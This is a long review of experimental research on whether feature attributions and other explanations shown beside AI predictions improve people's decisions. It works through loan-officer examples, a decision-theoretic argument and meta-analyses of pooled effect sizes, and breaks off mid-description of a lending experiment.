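# Explanations and attribute displays beside AI predictions: their effect on human decisions

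## What is shown beside an AI prediction, and what counts as a better decision?

In AI decision support, software predicts an outcome and a person decides what to do about it. Banks use it to judge whether a borrower will repay, hospitals to judge whether a patient is ill, and American courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The person often sees more than the prediction, such as the recorded facts of the case, how much each fact counted in the model's calculation, or figures on how similar people turned out. Designers add this material, usually under the name of explainable AI, hoping it will show people when to follow the prediction and when to overrule it. Many researchers have tested whether it does. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) reviewed the designs of more than 100 papers on people deciding with an AI's help in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*.

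A hypothetical loan applicant earns €42,000 a year, owes €18,000 and has held her job for six years. Each of these facts is an attribute (machine-learning papers call it a feature, psychologists a cue), and together they form her profile. A model trained on past loans estimates her chance of repaying at 55%, and the bank normally lends at 60% or above. A loan officer makes the final decision. The officer's screen could show any of the following.

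| Display | What the officer sees | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Bare profile | Income €42,000; debts €18,000; six years in the job | The applicant |
| Prediction | 55% chance of repayment | The model's output |
| Feature attribution | Average prediction 60; income +12; debts −20; job tenure +3 | The model's output for this applicant |
| Coefficients of a transparent model | 40 points, plus 1 per €1,000 of income, minus 2 per €1,000 of debt, plus 1.5 per year in the job | The model's rule for every applicant |
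| Per-attribute statistic | 48% of past borrowers with debts above €15,000 repaid, against 66% of the rest | Past borrowers |
| Counterfactual | With €5,000 more income, or €2,500 less debt, the prediction would reach 60% | The model |
| Similar past case | Income €41,000, debts €18,000, six years in the job; the model predicted 54%; the borrower defaulted | One past borrower, and the model |

Lai and colleagues also found that researchers had tried displaying confidence scores, if-then rules and written rationales. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) observe in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* that most experiments have used feature attributions. More of the papers in Lai and colleagues' survey used simple models, such as linear formulas and decision trees, than deep neural networks, and in some papers a researcher created both the prediction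 and its explanation by hand.

### How a feature attribution gets its numbers

A feature attribution divides one prediction into amounts, one for each attribute. The two common methods are SHAP and LIME. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, produces a sum:

f(x) = φ0 + Σφi

Here f(x) is the prediction for applicant x, φ0 is a starting value, and each φi is the amount credited to attribute i. For the loan applicant, 55 = 60 + 12 − 20 + 3. The starting value is typically the model's average prediction, but *The Explanation Game* (2019) notes that a designer can instead use the model's output for a chosen baseline case. This changes the credited amounts even though the model stays the same. The applicant's income looks good compared with the average borrower's, but it might not compared with that of the average borrower whom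 the bank accepts.

In a linear model, each attribution is the attribute's coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose the average borrower earns €30,000, owes €8,000 and has four years in the job. Her income is 12 thousand above average at 1 point each, which gives +12. Her debts are 10 thousand above average at −2 each, which gives −20, and two extra years at 1.5 each give +3. (Lundberg and Lee give the formula's constant, here 40, as the starting value for a linear model, but the attributions add up to her score only if the starting value is 60.) The attributions vary by applicant, although the coefficients are the same for everyone. A borrower who owes €5,000 would get +6 for debts because she owes less than average. An officer would be wrong to read "debts +6" as a sign that more debt raises the score, since the formula subtracts points for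 every euro owed.

In many models, an attribute's effect on the prediction is not fixed. Debts may matter more when income is low, and then the credit due to each attribute depends on the order in which one considers them. With nothing known about the applicant, the average prediction is 60. If her income is revealed first, the average rises to 70, so income is credited with 10. If her debts are revealed first, the average drops to 38, and adding her income then raises it to 52, so income is credited with 14. SHAP averages over all possible orders, which gives income 12 and debts −20 (the average of −22 and −18). Job tenure adds 3 in any order. The linear formula gave the same numbers for this applicant, but this model would treat other applicants quite differently, so the attributions for one case do not reveal the model's general rule.

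The averaging comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Lundberg and Lee showed that only this division meets three conditions. The amounts must add up to the prediction, an absent attribute must get nothing, and an attribute's amount must not fall when the model is revised to give it at least as large an effect whatever the other attributes are. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this result holds only after someone has chosen a rule for what the model predicts when some attributes are unknown. To hide an applicant's debts, the software could fill in the debts of borrowers in general, or those of borrowers with an income like hers. If high earners tend to owe more, the two rules give different amounts for the same applicant and the same model. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the second rule and offer the first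 as a simplifying approximation.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a different method, LIME. The software makes many altered copies of the case (5,000 in one of the paper's timings) and obtains the model's prediction for each. It then fits a short linear formula to those predictions, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original, and displays the formula's coefficients. In the paper's illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the display shows sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The formula only approximates the model. LIME's amounts need not add up to the prediction, and if the model's output is far from linear even close to the case, there may be no short linear formula that describes it faithfully.

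### Facts about the model and facts about the world

The −20 beside the applicant's debts comes from the model's calculation. It would still be −20 if debts had no bearing on repayment and the model had merely picked up a quirk of its training data. The 48% and 66% come from counting what borrowers did, so they don't depend on the model.

Ribeiro and colleagues give an example in which an attribution and a per-attribute statistic were both accurate but of little use for the task. They trained a classifier to sort online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and it got 94% of held-out posts right. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which is part of the messages' format. That word occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The attribution correctly described the classifier and the 99% correctly described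 the collection, but neither had anything to do with religion, and a classifier that relied on the word would fail on posts from elsewhere. A per-attribute statistic may not hold outside the records it was computed from.

The figure for debts also reflects other traits that go with large debts. Borrowers with large debts may also have lower incomes, so an officer cannot simply combine the figure for debts with one for income. Expressing the same counts as a likelihood ratio does not remove this overlap. If a third of borrowers owe more than €15,000, the ratio is about 1.6, meaning that debts this large are about 1.6 times as common among defaulters as among people who repaid.

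The counterfactual in the table describes the model. It gives the change that would move the prediction to 60%, but paying off €2,500 would not necessarily make a borrower more likely to repay. A similar past case can provide information about both the model and actual repayment, since it can show the real outcome next to the model's prediction. Chen and colleagues used two such cases at a time in their experiment. They also distinguish between how the model decides and how one ought to decide, a distinction they credit to earlier theoretical work. Feature attributions inform people only about how the model decides. To find an error, the officer has to work out how the decision ought to be made from what he or she already knows about lending.

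Ribeiro and colleagues expected, more or less, that a doctor who sees the model's reasons can compare them with medical knowledge and reject a bad prediction. The law also creates demand for explanations. *Article 86* of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems significantly affects them and they consider the effect harmful. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article does not prescribe attributions or any other format. The high-risk list includes creditworthiness assessment, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes. In lending, the explanation is owed to the applicant, not to the loan officer. It is uncertain whether a rejected borrower can use this right before 2 December 2027, because the July 2026 amendments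 postponed the rules that classify credit systems as high-risk until then. But the amendments kept 2 August 2026 as the Act's general date of application, and the amended *Article 113* does not name Article 86 among the exceptions.

### Scoring the decision

Decision quality means how well decisions match the outcomes observed later, or how much the decisions earn. These two measures can favor different decisions about the same applicant. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank €2,000, a default costs it €3,000, and an applicant has a 55% chance of repaying. Lending to her loses €250 on average, so an officer judged on the bank's earnings should decline. The bank's line is 60% because lending breaks even there. An officer judged on the share of correct calls should approve, because she is more likely to repay than default. Accuracy is the most common measure in the experiments that Lai and colleagues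 surveyed. Some researchers count false positives and false negatives separately when one mistake is worse than the other, and some ask for a probability and score how far it is from what happened.

Judging whether a decision is better requires a known outcome. Whether a song recommendation is good depends only on the listener's opinion, and nobody learns whether a declined loan applicant would have repaid. Experimenters therefore tend to use past cases with recorded outcomes, such as the loan records of Lending Club, an American lending company.

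The accuracy of a person's decisions does not by itself show how they used the AI. Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. In an invented experiment with 100 past loans, the AI is right on 80 of them.

| | Officers alone | AI alone | Prediction only | Prediction and attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 65 | 80 | 78 | 78 |
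| Under-reliance: rejected the AI when it was right, of 80 | – | – | 10 | 4 |
| Over-reliance: followed the AI when it was wrong, of 20 | – | – | 12 | 18 |

Officers make 13 more correct decisions with the full display than when working alone. This comparison shows whether the display as a whole helps, but not which part of it is responsible. In this example, the entire improvement came from the prediction.

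The comparison with the AI alone tests whether the person improves accuracy. Researchers use the term complementary performance when a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Here that would take at least 81 correct decisions, but the officers make 78 with the AI, slightly fewer than the AI makes alone. A bank might still want the officers for legal or accountability reasons, but it could not justify their presence by accuracy. Chen and colleagues list many experiments that failed to find complementary performance.

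Only a comparison with the AI's prediction alone isolates what the explanation adds. In the example, showing attributions doesn't change the officers' accuracy, because they wrongly reject the AI in six fewer cases but wrongly follow it in six more. The choice of baseline also matters in real data. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled the two comparisons separately, with 4,589 participants for explained predictions against no support and 7,706 for explained predictions against predictions alone. People did better with explained predictions than with no support, but adding the explanation to the prediction brought only a small further gain.

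Reliance is harder to measure than it looks in the table. An officer who approves a bad loan that the AI also favoured may have followed the AI or made the same mistake unaided. Some experimenters therefore ask for a decision before showing the AI's prediction, then count how often people switch. But committing to an answer first may itself change how people treat the advice.

### Trust, satisfaction and understanding

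Building trust has been a goal of explanations from early on. Ribeiro and colleagues began their case for LIME by remarking that people who do not trust a model will not use it. Lai and colleagues warn against confusing trust, which is an attitude, with reliance, which is a behaviour, because workload, time pressure, perceived risk and confidence in one's own judgement also affect whether people go along with an AI. More trust or reliance is good only when the AI is right. In the invented experiment, the officers agree with the AI on 82 loans when they see only the prediction and on 94 when they also see attributions. A researcher who treated agreement as a sign of trust would report a clear improvement, even though the officers make no more correct decisions when they see attributions.

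Satisfaction and decision quality can move in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which making people slow down and think improved their reliance on the AI but worsened their experience of using it. Survey answers are also hard to compare across studies because researchers often write their own questions and do not always publish them.

Understanding the model is another separate outcome. People's ratings of their own understanding are unreliable, since some believe they understand a model much better than they do. In the usual objective test, participants predict the model's output on new cases. A loan officer who had memorised the linear formula in the first table would get full marks on that test but still not know whether the applicant would repay.

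## Can an explanation add anything that the inputs do not already contain?

Software computes a feature attribution from the applicant's attributes and the model, and the loan officer can usually see the attributes and the prediction already. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) proved that such a display would have no value to someone who reasoned perfectly. An explanation can therefore help real officers only by compensating for imperfections in their reasoning.

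### The proof for an ideal reasoner

The argument starts from a decision task, which consists of the actions the person can take, the possible states of the world, a payoff for each combination of action and state, and the probability of each state before anyone looks at the case. For a loan, the actions are lending and declining, and the states are repayment and default. As before, lending gains €2,000 if the loan is repaid and loses €3,000 if it defaults, while declining has a payoff of zero. Whatever the person sees before deciding is a signal.

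Guo, Ustun and Hullman then imagine a rational agent who knows how often each signal occurs together with each state. The agent sees the signal, works out the probability of repayment and takes the action with the higher average payoff. Its average payoff over all cases is R:

R(V) = Σ p(v) × max over a of [ Σ p(s | v) u(a, s) ]

Here V is the signal, v is one value it can take, a is an action, s is a state and u is the payoff. R is also the most that a person who sees only the same signal can achieve on average.

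The example of a small hypothetical bank shows why explanations cannot raise this ceiling. The bank records two attributes of each applicant, and its 100 past applicants are typical of future ones.

| Income | Debts | Applicants | Repaid | Prediction | Attributions (average prediction 68) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 40 | 36 (90%) | 88% | Income +10, debts +10 |
| High | High | 20 | 13 (65%) | 63% | Income +10, debts −15 |
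| Low | Low | 20 | 11 (55%) | 63% | Income −15, debts +10 |
| Low | High | 20 | 6 (30%) | 38% | Income −15, debts −15 |

An agent who knew nothing about individual applicants would lend to all of them, since 66 in 100 repay, and would earn €300 per applicant. An agent who saw the profiles would lend only to the two high-income rows, where the repayment rate is above the break-even point of 60%, and would earn €650 per applicant.

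The screen now also shows the prediction and the attributions. Everyone in a given row has the same prediction and attributions, so the new columns do not split any row into better and worse borrowers. The agent still puts the chance of repayment in the third row at 55% and still declines, although the model predicts 63%. The payoff stays at €650.

The attributions do contain information about repayment. An agent who saw only the predictions could not tell the second row from the third, and would earn €600. Adding the attributions would let the agent separate the two rows and earn €650, but so would adding the profile.

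Proposition 1 of the paper states this in general form. If X is the attributes, Ŷ the prediction and Z an explanation computed from them, then R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ). The proof relies on a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s: a signal computed from another signal is never worth more than the original, whatever the decision. When X includes everything the model uses, the prediction is redundant as well. LIME's random sampling makes no difference, because the randomness is unrelated to repayment. A perfectly faithful explanation of the model's calculation is as redundant for this agent as an inaccurate one.

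### Limits that an explanation could correct

Guo, Ustun and Hullman conclude that anyone who offers an explanation is assuming that the people who receive it fall short of the ideal. They describe several ways people might fall short.

A misinformed agent has an imprecise view of the applicant's profile. For example, a loan officer who skims thirty attributes, or has only a vague idea how much debts matter, may find it easier to judge the applicant from a short list of attributions. A misoptimising agent has the right beliefs but does not always act on them, perhaps for lack of time. This person could compare the attributes that counted most in the model with those he would have stressed himself, and follow the AI when they match. This is only a rule of thumb, because the model can still be wrong when the attributes match. Someone who knows nothing about lending has nothing to compare the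 attributions with, and benefits only if the display also includes information about outcomes, such as how often the AI is right.

The ideal agent also knows the whole "Repaid" column of the table in advance, which a newly hired officer does not. Per-attribute statistics and past cases with known outcomes can therefore give the new officer information they could not work out from the profile. Attributions are a weaker substitute because they describe only the model. An officer who trusted them in the third row would lend at a loss.

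An extra signal never harms an ideal agent, because the agent can ignore it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether this holds for professionals. They had 227 radiologists diagnose chest X-rays from past patients, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used. They measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five chest specialists, since most of these conditions have no definitive test. The clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses on average, but the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was very confident and made them worse when it was uncertain.

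In the statistical model that best fitted the data, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. Suppose half the patients with some complaint have a disease, and a certain shadow on the X-ray is three times as common in those with the disease as in those without it. The shadow raises the probability of disease to 75%, and an AI that has detected the same shadow also predicts 75%. A radiologist who counts these as two separate pieces of evidence triples the odds twice and arrives at 90%, when the correct figure is still 75%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that people who double-count in this way can decide worse with an AI than without one.

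An attribution that highlighted the shadow might help the radiologist avoid counting it twice. This is perhaps the clearest case in which an explanation could help a real person even if it would be useless to an ideal reasoner. But Agarwal and colleagues showed their radiologists predictions without explanations, so their experiment did not test this.

### When the person sees less than the model, or more

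The proof assumes that the person sees the attributes the software used to compute the explanation. If the invented bank's screen showed debts but hid income, even an ideal officer would earn only €550 per applicant. The prediction would then be useful, because among applicants with low debts, a prediction of 88% implies a high income and 63% a low one. Knowing both attributes, the officer would again earn €650. Attributions would still add nothing in this example, but they could if more attributes were hidden.

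An officer may also know things that the model does not. Suppose conversations reveal that five of the 20 applicants with high income and high debts are about to lose their jobs. Only one of these five repaid, while 12 of the other 15 did. Declining the five raises the payoff from €650 to €750. All 20 have the same prediction and the same attributions, so neither could have identified the five. Private knowledge raises the best achievable payoff, but the explanation remains redundant for an ideal agent. A reminder that the model ignores job prospects might help a less than ideal officer, but a plain note could provide it without any attributions.

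In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test of whether experts have knowledge that the inputs do not contain. They matched patients with identical recorded attributes and swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the doctors had used only those attributes, swapping would improve the decisions about as often as it made them worse.

The data covered 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine attributes. In 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine, swapping the doctors' decisions between the two patients made the decisions worse in 42 pairs and better in two. The doctors evidently used information that is not in the score. They may have asked whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely.

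The same doctors were less accurate overall than a simple rule based on the score. Their decisions to admit or discharge matched the patient's later course 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time, while missing slightly more of the patients who needed care (2% instead of 1%). So a person can predict less accurately than a formula and still have information that the formula lacks. The test relies on the assumption that admitting a patient does not change the outcome, which is doubtful in a hospital.

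### Three measures of an explanation's value

To separate what an explanation could achieve from what it does achieve, Guo, Ustun and Hullman define three quantities.

The theoretic value is R(X) − R(∅), the ideal agent's payoff with the attributes minus its payoff with no information about the case. At the invented bank this is €650 − €300 = €350. It is the same for every type of explanation because it depends only on the decision task. If it is close to zero, telling cases apart adds little to the payoff, and there is little reason to expect any explanation to help. If people have private knowledge, their decisions can serve as a proxy for it. The ceiling must then be raised if the ideal agent's payoff is higher with both the attributes and those decisions than with the attributes alone.

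The human-complementary value is the part of this gain that is not already available from people's decisions. Suppose the officers, working without explanations, lend to everyone with low debts. An ideal agent who saw only those decisions would earn €550, so an explanation could add up to €100. The calculation measures how much information people's decisions contain, not how good the decisions are. An officer who reliably chose the wrong applicants would score as high as one who reliably chose the right ones, because the agent could reverse the wrong choices.

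The behavioural value, which can be negative, is the actual change when people receive the explanation, ideally measured in an experiment that assigns it at random. If attributions raised the officers' earnings from €550 to €580, the behavioural value would be €30.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman illustrate the first two quantities with chest radiographs and a simplified choice about a biopsy. A biopsy has a payoff of 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not, and doing nothing always has a payoff of 0.5. Ideal use of the available information would raise the average payoff by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline. The information in LIME and SHAP displays alone would raise it by much less. Displays of similar cases would raise it by more than LIME and SHAP, but still by well under 0.12, so an agent would have to go back to the radiograph for most of the benefit.

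The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which suggests that the doctors' decisions had captured little of the possible gain. The researchers derived these decisions by applying a fixed rule to radiologists' written reports, so they were not real biopsy decisions. They also had to group similar radiographs together, because an agent who treated every image as unique would memorise the answers. Nobody made decisions with the explanations, so the example has no behavioural value.

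Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalyse two earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Without explanations, their decisions contained only about a fifth of the attainable value. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points over the AI's prediction alone. In the other, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations had almost no human-complementary value, and their effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points. Guo, Ustun and Hullman argue that their method would have predicted this failure.

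The hotel experiment also included a display that highlighted words at random, which raised accuracy by 7 points even though the highlights contained no information about the model or the review. Perhaps they made people read more closely, or made the AI seem more credible. Much of an explanation's effect can therefore come from something other than its content. The paper cautions that the most informative display is not necessarily the most helpful.

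### Finding the information that people have not used

If an explanation can help only by supplying what a person has missed, a designer needs to know what that is. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the same ideal agent. It first calculates the payoff the agent could get from people's decisions alone, then how much that payoff rises when another signal is added.

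They applied this to an existing experiment in which 5,524 people watched videos, estimated the chance that each was a deepfake, and could revise their answers after seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers calculated the total value an ideal agent could get from the AI's predictions, people's answers before and after seeing them, and seven hand-labelled properties of the videos, such as blurriness. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of that value, people's first answers about 15%, and their revised answers about 30%. Even after people had seen the AI's predictions, their answers lacked more than half of the information in those predictions.

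The analysis also showed which properties people had overlooked. For example, information about a flickering face would have added more to people's answers than to the AI's predictions, so people were using it less than the AI was. Seeing the prediction barely changed how much most of the properties could still add to people's answers. Guo, Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that people relied on the AI without processing the video's other information. This interpretation is only partly convincing, because people who simply copied the AI would have scored the same 65% as it did.

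The paper's new display, ILIV-SHAP, is meant to direct attention to such gaps. It divides among the attributes the payoff that an ideal agent would gain by adding the prediction to the person's own decision, whereas SHAP divides the prediction itself. The designer first collects decisions that people made without aid on similar cases, and uses them to estimate how much the prediction adds. The software then calculates how this gain grows as the model receives one attribute after another, and averages over all orders, as SHAP does. An attribute gets a high score if it matters to the outcome in a way that people's own decisions have not captured. An ideal agent would still gain nothing from the display, because the profile determines the scores.

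To test it, the researchers asked 421 Americans to estimate house prices in Ames, Iowa. Each participant saw 12 houses, described by six attributes, and later revised the estimates with an AI's help. Two attributes, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, appeared only as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" on altered scales, so participants could make little use of them. One AI used all six attributes and the other used only the four understandable ones. The researchers added noise to the first AI, which made the two nearly equal in accuracy. Participants saw the prediction alone, the prediction with SHAP values, or SHAP values with the high-scoring attributes highlighted.

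| Reduction in average error, in percentage points | Prediction only | SHAP | SHAP with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI using all six attributes | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| AI using the four understandable attributes | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

SHAP values alone did not improve on the bare prediction with either AI. With the AI that used the disguised attributes, people who saw the highlights improved by about one point more than those who saw only the prediction, the gain that the paper emphasises. With the other AI, they improved by about one point less. The significance tests seem to count every estimate as a separate observation (840 from 70 people in the most successful condition), which would make the results look more certain than they are. Guo, Wu and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept, since they created the gap in people's knowledge themselves by disguising two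 attributes.

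## Do explanations raise accuracy on average?

In the house-price experiment, SHAP values did not make people more accurate than the prediction alone did. Researchers have made the same comparison dozens of times with other tasks and explanations, and several meta-analyses have pooled the results. On average, adding an explanation to a prediction improves people's accuracy very little, if at all.

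### A typical experiment

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues reported one of the pooled experiments in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021). They recruited 300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Half used American census records to judge whether a person had a high or low income. The other half used attributes such as age and number of earlier offences to judge whether a defendant would reoffend within two years.

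Each half had three groups of 50 people. One group saw only the profile, another also saw an AI's prediction, and the third saw the profile, the prediction and an explanation. The explanation was a short rule, called an anchor, listing the attribute values that were enough to produce the prediction regardless of the person's other attributes. For the census records, a rule might be "if married with a university degree, then high income". After 10 practice cases, each participant judged 50 cases and was told after each one whether their answer was right. Guessing would have been right half the time.

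The group averages below, except the AI's, come from *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), which included the experiment.

| Average accuracy | No AI | Prediction only | Prediction and rule | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 64% | 70% | 73% | 84% |
| Reoffending | 64% | 64% | 60% | 69% |

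In Alufaisan and colleagues' study, people who saw both the prediction and the rule explaining it were nine points more accurate on the income task than people working alone. People who saw only the prediction were six points more accurate, and the three-point difference between these two groups could easily be due to chance. On the reoffending task, neither the prediction nor the rule helped. The group with the rule had the lowest average, but the differences between the three groups were not significant.

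Participants followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and seeing the rule did not significantly change this. Each participant saw a different random set of cases, so the AI was more accurate for some people than for others. The AI's accuracy on a participant's cases was the strongest predictor of how well that participant did. Only 14 of the 200 people who saw predictions were more accurate than the AI, and just four of those had seen the rule.

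To pool experiments with different tasks, researchers convert each gap between groups into a standardised mean difference (SMD), which is the gap divided by the spread of individual scores. On the income task, the rule's gain of three points divided by a spread of 10.6 gives 0.28. On the reoffending task, a loss of 3.9 points divided by a spread of 7.0 gives −0.55. A meta-analysis can therefore take one positive and one negative result from this experiment.

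### The pooled figures

Haag's meta-analysis is the largest to pool direct comparisons with prediction-only support, drawing on 33 studies in 27 articles. It averages the standardized mean differences, giving more weight to more precise results.

| Comparison | SMD | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained prediction against no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained prediction against prediction alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
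| – studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| – studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| – feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| – similar cases | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| – counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

If individual scores have a spread of about 10 percentage points, as on the income task, an SMD of 0.52 means about five more correct decisions in every 100, and an SMD of 0.09 means about one more.

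Even the one extra decision may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear assignment of people to groups or the removal of participants afterwards. Explanations seemed to help more in the riskier studies, with an SMD of 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the overall SMD drops to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. The low-risk studies are compatible with a small benefit, but their interval ends at 0.14, or about one and a half extra correct decisions in 100, so a large average benefit is unlikely.

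Haag found no significant difference between the effects of the three types of explanation (p = 0.49), so the results don't show that feature attributions work best, even though they are the only type with a significant effect of their own. The categories are also broad. Haag counts heatmaps over images and overall rankings of attributes as feature attributions, and groups anchor rules like those in the income experiment with counterfactuals.

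### How much the studies disagree

A pooled average is most informative when the studies it combines have similar results. The I² statistic measures the percentage of the variation between results that goes beyond what chance would produce. Haag found an I² of 86% when comparing explained predictions with no support, and 50% when comparing them with predictions alone.

In the comparison with predictions alone, removing five unusual results lowered I² to 15% and barely changed the average. Haag concludes that a few unusual conditions cause most of the variation between results. The stable average is reassuring, but removing the most extreme results will always make the rest look more alike. If explanations help a lot in some situations and do harm in others, one would expect to see this in the extreme results.

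From their smaller collection of experiments, Schemmer and colleagues calculated the range in which the true effect of adding an explanation would probably fall in a new setting. It runs from −0.59 to 0.74, so a bank that adds explanations to its predictions could see its officers' accuracy clearly improve or clearly decline, and the average gives little guidance about which to expect.

Haag's figures apply only to classification, in which each answer is right or wrong, and not to experiments in which people estimate a quantity, such as a house price. The analysis also excludes experiments in which the same people tried several displays, because they might have used what they learned from one with the next. Of 235 articles that measured people's performance with relevant explanations, Haag excluded 82 because they had no comparison group without explanations. Performance is measured as the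 share of correct answers, so all mistakes count equally, even if some are more serious than others.

### What other reviews found

Schemmer and colleagues reached a similar result four years earlier with nine articles. They found an SMD of 0.59 for explained predictions compared with no support, and 0.07 compared with predictions alone, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30 for the latter. The two meta-analyses share some experiments, and Haag took some measures of spread from the earlier one, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. They also classify confidence scores differently. Schemmer and colleagues count a confidence score as an explanation, while Haag treats a prediction with a confidence score as prediction-only support.

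In the earlier analysis, people with explained predictions did much better than people working alone when the task involved text (0.72), but no better when it involved a table of attributes (0.01), the format more relevant to loans and medical records. However, the eight table results come from only two articles, and seven of those results concern criminal defendants. Reoffending is hard for both people and software to predict, so the difficulty of that task may explain the result better than the format of the data.

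In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers (experiments with several groups or measures supplied more than one). On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (SMD 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (SMD −0.23), so there was no complementary performance. Neither figure differed significantly between displays with and without an explanation, and the researchers suggest that the field should give explanations less attention.

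That advice is stronger than their evidence supports. They compared results with and without explanations across all the experiments, which also differed in tasks, participants and AI systems. These differences could hide a real effect of explanations. Haag's analysis is better suited to the question because each of its comparisons is made within one experiment.

The 2024 analysis did find that results depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both (0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People identified 81% of bird pictures correctly on their own and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they went from 55% on their own to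 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

The same team published a follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), in which AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the results. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, all on generative AI. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). But the analysis does not compare explained predictions with predictions alone, so the systems that gave explanations may have given better advice. The researchers tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the differences as descriptive. They also excluded simple predictive models, such as the loan models described earlier.

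For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the areas that mattered most to the model's classification. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of these maps without pooling their results into a single figure. The maps sometimes helped, but they commonly made no difference or made people's performance worse. They helped less often when people classified the image themselves than when the task was about the AI, such as predicting its output.

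When people classified images themselves, any benefit usually came only when the AI was right. The journal version of *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (2025) adds that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, while the method used to produce the map had surprisingly little effect. If explanations help mainly when the AI is right, their effect on average accuracy must depend on how often it is right.

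### Why the same explanation can raise or lower accuracy

Suppose people follow 80% of an AI's right predictions and 50% of its wrong ones. An explanation makes the AI more persuasive in both cases, and the figures rise to 90% and 70%. If there are only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong prediction gets the right answer, so

accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

Here p is the share of predictions that are right, r is the share of right predictions people follow, and w is the share of wrong predictions they follow. The table shows the effect of adding the explanation over 100 decisions.

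| | AI right on 80 of 100 | AI right on 60 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions followed | 64 → 72 | 48 → 54 |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 10 → 6 | 20 → 12 |
| Correct decisions | 74 → 78 | 68 → 66 |

People respond to the explanation the same way in both columns, catching only 30% of the AI's mistakes, down from 50% without it. They make four more correct decisions with the better AI and two fewer with the worse one. The explanation would make no net difference to accuracy if the AI were right two-thirds of the time.

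Averaging these two experiments with equal weight would give a gain of one correct decision in 100, about the size of Haag's pooled effect. Neither experiment found an effect of that size, and the average would hide that people caught fewer mistakes in both. Haag could not test how much the real results depend on the AI's accuracy, because most studies did not report suitable measures or differed too little from one another.

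A small lending experiment in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) produced almost exactly this kind of cancellation. The researchers asked 121 people to decide on 12 loan applications, each described by six attributes such as income and credit score. Lending experience was not required. Everyone saw an AI's recommendation to lend or decline, which was right for eight applications and wrong for four. One group also saw the financial result, in dollars, that the model predicted for each option, and another saw how important each attribute was to the model overall. The researchers scored the decisions against estimated payoffs.

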